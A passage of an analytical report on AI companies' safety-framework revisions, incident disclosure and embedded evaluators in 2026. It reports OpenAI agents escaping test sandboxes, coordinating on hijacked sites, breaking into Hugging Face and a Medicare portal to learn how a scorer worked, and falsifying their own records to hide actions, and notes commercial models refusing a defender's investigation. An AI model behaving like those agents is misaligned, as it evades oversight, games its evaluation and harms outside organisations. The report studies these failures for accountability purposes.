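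The real results are similar. Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were xAI's, and it had published none for them. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading, which includes changes that companies mentioned too vaguely, and 118 (30 per cent) were silent on the lenient reading, which excludes them. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve, but wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".

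Some of the unannounced changes concerned outside scrutiny. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In the next version of its safety rules, it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party testing, and it did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

### Do companies hide bad news?

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share falls to slightly less than half of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to stop training.

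If vague mentions don't count as disclosure, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened their safety rules and 52 per cent of those that strengthened them. If vague mentions do count, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the changes that weakened their rules.

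Structural secrecy, Vaughan's explanation for why NASA's senior managers missed the O-ring problem, could explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why the gaps would favour the company. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits organisations that advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, but does not claim that anyone intended it. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though some of those revisions contained only two or four strengthenings.

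Language models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed disputed and doubtful cases. Other runs and versions of Claude checked the results, but no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's revisions made up 165 of the 392 changes. Their strict rates, 56 and 67 per cent, are close to the average and show no obvious favouritism, but an independent human coder would make the study more convincing.

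Announced changes were hard to distinguish from partially announced ones. On this question, two other Claude models' agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate is therefore more dependable, but it drops to 49 per cent when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments.

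A *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion, discloses changes much better than a written summary. Zhu examined one for a small revision that Anthropic made in April 2026. It marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two of them on a strict reading. This result is almost guaranteed, since a complete redline shows every change. Readers still have to work out which edits matter, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five changes. Zhu therefore wants developers to list each material change and state its direction.

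Even that would help only if companies gave every revision a new version number. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered text but kept the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

### Anthropic's announced retreat

Anthropic lists redlines (marked-up copies showing what changed) beside several versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not beside version 3.0 of February 2026, its largest revision. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In version 3.0, its promise to delay applies only when it has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable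 model.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons openly. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

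Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

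Anthropic is right that its pause would not stop anyone else, but every competitor can make the same argument. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar argument for this reason, from researchers who justified publishing hazardous work on the grounds that others would soon publish it. OpenAI's framework already lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, and Google DeepMind's lets it consider risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against one another could lower their standards together.

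Announcing the change made Anthropic easier to hold to account, because critics could dispute its reasons. In 2024, Anthropic had replaced a broad promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of that revision. The 2026 account ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes went unmentioned on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but didn't mention, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

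Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports on time. Holding the company to its safety goals is harder, because it can miss one without breaking a promise. In August 2026, Anthropic cited the safeguards in its risk reports as its reason not to pause. Outsiders could look up those safeguards but could not see whether staff were following them.

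## How openly do AI companies disclose incidents?

Outsiders can judge a company's safeguards better after one fails, if they hear about the failure. In 2026 they heard about several *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer had authorised. How soon they heard, and from whom, varied widely.

### What a useful report contains

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is short but contains most of what a reader needs. The company described how the intruder got in and what it reached, and explained that its own monitoring software had detected the attack by connecting several suspicious signals. It identified the weakness in how it processed datasets, listed its repairs and advised customers to replace their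 access tokens. It also admitted what it didn't yet know, including whether the intruder had reached customers' data and which AI model had carried out the attack.

Readers need different parts of an incident report. Customers need to know what happened to protect themselves. Companies with similar systems need to know the contributing causes because they may have the same weakness. Regulators can use the account of how staff found the problem to judge whether the company's monitoring works or the company was lucky. Everyone can use the list of changes to check later whether the company made them.

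Hugging Face also advised others to have an open model ready for investigating attacks. When it asked commercial AI models to help analyse this one, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own computers instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, came out quickly, on 27 July. A day later Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recommended as a crash course in modern security.

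### Where people report incidents and flaws

Anyone who learns of an incident can submit it to a public database. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which screen public submissions and publish those that pass. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call these databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The databases also lack support from industry and government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, a national database on American dams receives records from engineers, professional bodies and federal programmes. Public databases are also of little use for events that only the developer saw, such as the hypothetical near miss in which an agent used a forgotten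 password.

Outside researchers can report a *flaw*, a weakness that could lead to an incident but hasn't yet. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue that people who find flaws in AI systems lack the protections that security researchers have. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers may have to break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account for it. Not every developer gives ordinary users a way to report harm, and the existing forms don't always include a question about what the harm was.

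Companies also report flaws to each other in private. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered a break-in to Artifactory, a program that supplied software to agents during tests. The next day, according to its technical report, OpenAI told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw behind the break-in. Software companies are used to reporting flaws this way, but they had no similar routine for telling others that an AI agent had found and used one. The public learned of the agent's role only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

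OpenAI and Hugging Face then solved the Hugging Face case by talking to each other. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face again and learned that two of the credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone. A permanent arrangement for such exchanges would need clear legal rules, because companies fear liability and competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

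### Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents

In the spring, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a swarm of them had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI did not disclose this and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI then accepted that it needed to be more open about such events, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It promised to share a framework within weeks for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026)), and it sent the European Union's regulators an incident report (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026)).

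In June another agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

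| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first | Did outsiders investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before the press report, according to unnamed employees | Early September | Reuters | OpenAI filed a report with EU regulators |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The Australian government | A government taskforce did |
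| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (suspicious activity), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research did, at OpenAI's request |

The Medicare case involved three delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in, which it found while searching the records of billions of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and the public learned of it 14 days after that. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days before it told the agency "validating and investigating the facts".

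Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. The second is harder to excuse, because Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days of OpenAI's email, so OpenAI could have asked it to help check the facts much earlier. Hugging Face, by comparison, published a notice before finishing its investigation. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid sending a foreign government a false alarm, and it was investigating activity on several Australian websites at once. The third delay was partly the government's choice, since the documents show its staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready.

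OpenAI also sent its email reporting that its own agent had broken into a government computer to the wrong place. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public can send tips about weaknesses in the agency's systems. The agency's security team found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

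On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report the same day (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's report is most revealing about the warnings the company missed. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the break-in to Artifactory came to light on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed security tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

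According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although a team had seen it in May. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has not explained why the May observation did not reach those leaders, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such events. Other companies could learn a lot from an explanation, since in any large organisation one team's warning can fail to reach another.

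OpenAI is more forthcoming about technical causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded them for tampering with their surroundings. OpenAI has since restricted network access during tests and will apply its safety benchmarks to models it doesn't intend to release, according to CyberScoop.

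METR and Redwood Research focused on what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues disagree slightly with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while they think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have found it legitimately. OpenAI also describes this belief but gives it less weight. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not by itself stop agents that are trying to inspect the scorer.

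The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined, as experiments in hiding their actions. This matters to any company that builds a near-miss log from agents' records, because the log is only as reliable as those records.

### What the investigators could not examine

On 28 July, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder summarises the access METR considered necessary for a thorough investigation, only some of which the investigators got.

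| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the damage |
| Complete records of the relevant agents | About 1,300 records, covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
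| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the research model either, because it had locked the model away after the attack. It also went beyond the original plan for a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and increased the number of records from about 285 to about 1,300.

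Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed to exclude the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were too long for them to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

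They also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers may still wonder which passages would have been blunter without that concern.

The exclusions matter most for understanding how OpenAI staff handled the warnings in May and June. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes. OpenAI did volunteer some embarrassing facts, which makes the account more believable but doesn't show that it is complete.

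### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

The three incidents came to light in different ways. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, employees told a journalist about the wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records. OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any of them. But it informed Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion, and it publicly admitted its role the next day, when Hugging Face still hadn't said whose agents were responsible.

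AI companies sometimes disclose incidents without a legal order. Anthropic did so after its models broke into three organisations' systems. ITPro reports that in September OpenAI revealed six more cases of agents misbehaving, though by then it was under pressure over the wiki. It is unclear what share of incidents companies disclose, because nobody knows how many they have kept to themselves.

Some incidents are probably unknown even to the companies. Australian officials had not detected the Medicare break-in, so if OpenAI had not searched its old records, neither side might ever have known. A developer that never searches its records will have a shorter list of incidents than OpenAI and may look safer. For the same reason, Edmondson's most open nursing units appeared to make the most errors. The known cases therefore can't be used to rank AI companies by safety or honesty. A fairer comparison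 would need independent reviewers to check random samples of agents' records at every company.

The three cases do support the narrower conclusion that when disclosure is voluntary, its timing depends on whether the company thinks an incident is worth reporting and when it feels certain enough to do so. In OpenAI's case, that judgement left a government uninformed for a month.

### How to design a shared reporting system

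Wei and Heim looked for alternatives in nine American industries with established reporting systems, from nuclear power to pesticides. They mainly warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, as the FAA found with its first reporting programme for pilots. They suggest that a government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

Reporting serious harm is usually mandatory, and the reports go to a regulator. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, perhaps because companies took more care. The study also found that companies exploited a gap in some states' rules, which exempted encrypted data. They did not report thefts of this data even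 when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. AI rules could have a similar gap if they covered only released models, since an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may have this weakness.

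A mandate can also let companies report an incident before they have all the facts. Wei and Heim suggest that companies send a brief notice soon after discovering a serious incident and add details as they investigate. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have warned Australia in August and spent the next month checking the facts.

A reporting system limited to actual harm would miss most of the lessons. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission weeks before they attacked anyone, and a rule that covered near misses could have required a report in May. But too low a threshold would produce more trivial reports than the recipient could handle, and a vague one would let companies argue that nothing reportable had happened, as carmakers have done over safety defects.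 It would help to list specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should be offline. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

The choice between confidential and public reports depends on who is reporting and what they reveal. An employee may need anonymity to avoid retaliation, while a company that has broken into someone's system has a weaker claim to anonymity. If a report describes an unrepaired security flaw, the recipient could publish a version without the details of the attack, as in Navaie's scheme. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court.

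Wei and Heim see advantages in having a government body that cannot punish anyone collect voluntary reports, as NASA does in aviation. They doubt that AI companies would take part as readily as airlines did. When American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies compete intensely, have almost no unions to help run a scheme, and sell systems that can cause harm in many industries at once. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits, so their study is better evidence about how to build a reporting system than about how much harm it would prevent.

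Sending incident reports to several agencies can be as bad as having no agency to send them to. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard for anyone to combine the information. A single national contact point for AI incidents could pass each report to the agencies that need it. If Australia had had such a contact point, staffed around the clock, OpenAI's email could have reached the prime minister's office within hours.

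## What can independent evaluators see and publish inside an AI company?

An incident report contains only what a company noticed and chose to disclose. Independent evaluators could look for what it leaves out, but until recently most of them worked from outside the company, sending a model questions and tasks through an interface much as a customer would.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

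In the invented near miss, an agent used a forgotten password to enter a database. An evaluator who tested the finished model from outside would learn only that it is good at programming problems. If she worked inside the company, she could read the log of that run and look for similar runs. She could also find out whether training had rewarded such solutions, and whether anyone had spent the two weeks needed to disconnect the test machines.

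Outside tests are also weak evidence about *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, because a scheming model may behave well during tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, argues that testing the final version won't be enough to judge this danger. It wants outsiders to examine the training run as well, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Some dangerous models never reach customers. For example, OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

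An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company, with access to internal systems, records or staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

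*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that the early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by METR, now the best-known evaluator, should not be considered an audit. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read private evidence. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could be published. In June, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers of such a post can't tell whether mild wording reflects the evidence or the company's review.

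### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as still off limits.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. An unjustified redaction could therefore embarrass Anthropic, but readers still wouldn't see the missing passage.

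Anthropic's independent evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, also has access like an employee's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A trial period makes sense for access, since a careless newcomer could leak secrets, but less sense for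 conclusions. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will have read its review before deciding whether to give it that extra access and freedom, so it has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes attacking models to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic named Faculty, the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. In mid-October, Anthropic still described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

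### OpenAI's four assignments

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. The table compares the four groups' assignments with METR's at Anthropic. Most of the details about OpenAI come from a post by thezvi that quotes the companies' announcements.

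| Evaluator | Assignment and length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, under a pledge of ongoing access | Its own assessments, without approval, minus information in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; a team of six for four months | Two reports, minus confidential information |
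| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the first phase covers only that run | Its findings, minus confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the inside of the model | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

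METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing. It can test intermediate versions of the model, and it can read OpenAI's monitoring records and records of the model's behaviour in training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but have not settled its scope. METR has already tested monitoring systems at both companies.

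Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

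The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of people Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called *attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

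Attestation keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of a published report. But if an engineer who isn't on the list wanted to tell Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, OpenAI would have to hear about the conversation before it properly began. An employee who is afraid of her managers would probably say nothing, and she may be the one Apollo most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally, but neither helps an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

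OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). As with coordinated disclosure of software flaws, the delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Amodei described ongoing, employee-like access for evaluators who check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. His wording is a fair standard because Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment.

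OpenAI's programme does not meet that standard. Apollo's and Transluce's contracts last a few months at most. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four evaluators seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators "find your blind spots". Without Slack, evaluators would also miss much of what employees tell one another. thezvi notes that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

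Some of the critics have a personal interest. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October all said the terms fell short of Altman's pledge and would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But readers can check the critics' main points against the published terms, which contain the same limits. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which described access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

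OpenAI defends the programme by saying that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what evaluators may receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, which is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

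The programme may still produce valuable findings. Apollo and METR will examine training, which an outside tester could not do, and thezvi thinks all four assignments are worth having. OpenAI could still keep the promise by extending the assignments, but so far it has offered only short research projects on subjects it agreed to.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They set five conditions:

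- Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, they do no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only to protect critical interests, such as security or intellectual property, and only within a time limit. Evaluators can also speak directly to the board.
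- The company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues even if they reach one.
- Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to data about customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic nearly meets the last condition, but it makes an exception for model architecture, which the signatories did not. That exception could keep METR from examining the kind of design that Balesni and Korbak had warned about at OpenAI. SecureBio's arrangement fails the first condition, editorial control, because SecureBio needs permission to publish.

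OpenAI does better on the second condition because it has four specialist organisations working on different problems, while Anthropic has given its fullest access to only one. But evaluators who each see a different part of a company have little basis for disagreeing about the whole, so OpenAI would gain more from having four if their assignments overlapped.

The Forum has also written a standard set of terms, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to adopt. With a standard, evaluators would not each have to negotiate alone with a company that can choose a different evaluator. Unusual restrictions would also be easier to spot. Today a reader has to compare several announcements to learn that Transluce can't write about internal models while METR, at another company, can.

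### Trade secrets and the October negotiations

The companies limit access mainly because they fear evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has seen how one trains its models could unintentionally help the other.

Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

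Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company could decide which facts are confidential without approving the full text. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were far looser than those the anonymous sources had described ten days earlier.

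The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and preventing evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The first measure would protect secrets, but it isn't worth adopting because few engineers would criticise their managers in front of a colleague sent to listen. The second is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would stop METR from comparing the two companies, which is one of the best reasons to have outside evaluators. NASA's scheme is useful to pilots partly because it collects reports from every airline.

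### What Anthropic removed in November

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR had also interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the result.

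METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind of evidence readers would most want to check. METR had the access it needed, but the public has to trust its judgement.

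Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both are plausible reasons to keep the details from competitors, but a company could still share them confidentially with a regulator or a second evaluator. The second evaluator could then say whether it reached the same conclusion.

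The case does not test the October terms. McCandlish said the work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in a few categories. The first reports under the new terms will show whether limiting redactions to "narrow" categories leaves more of the evidence public.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which no one could have found from the company's public documents alone. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI but said the pace of its research had not yet doubled. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that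 the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was not false, and Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the difference. But the public learned how close the estimate was only from an outside evaluator that had both versions.

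### Who pays, and who gets invited back

METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models and free *tokens*, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would make its work harder.

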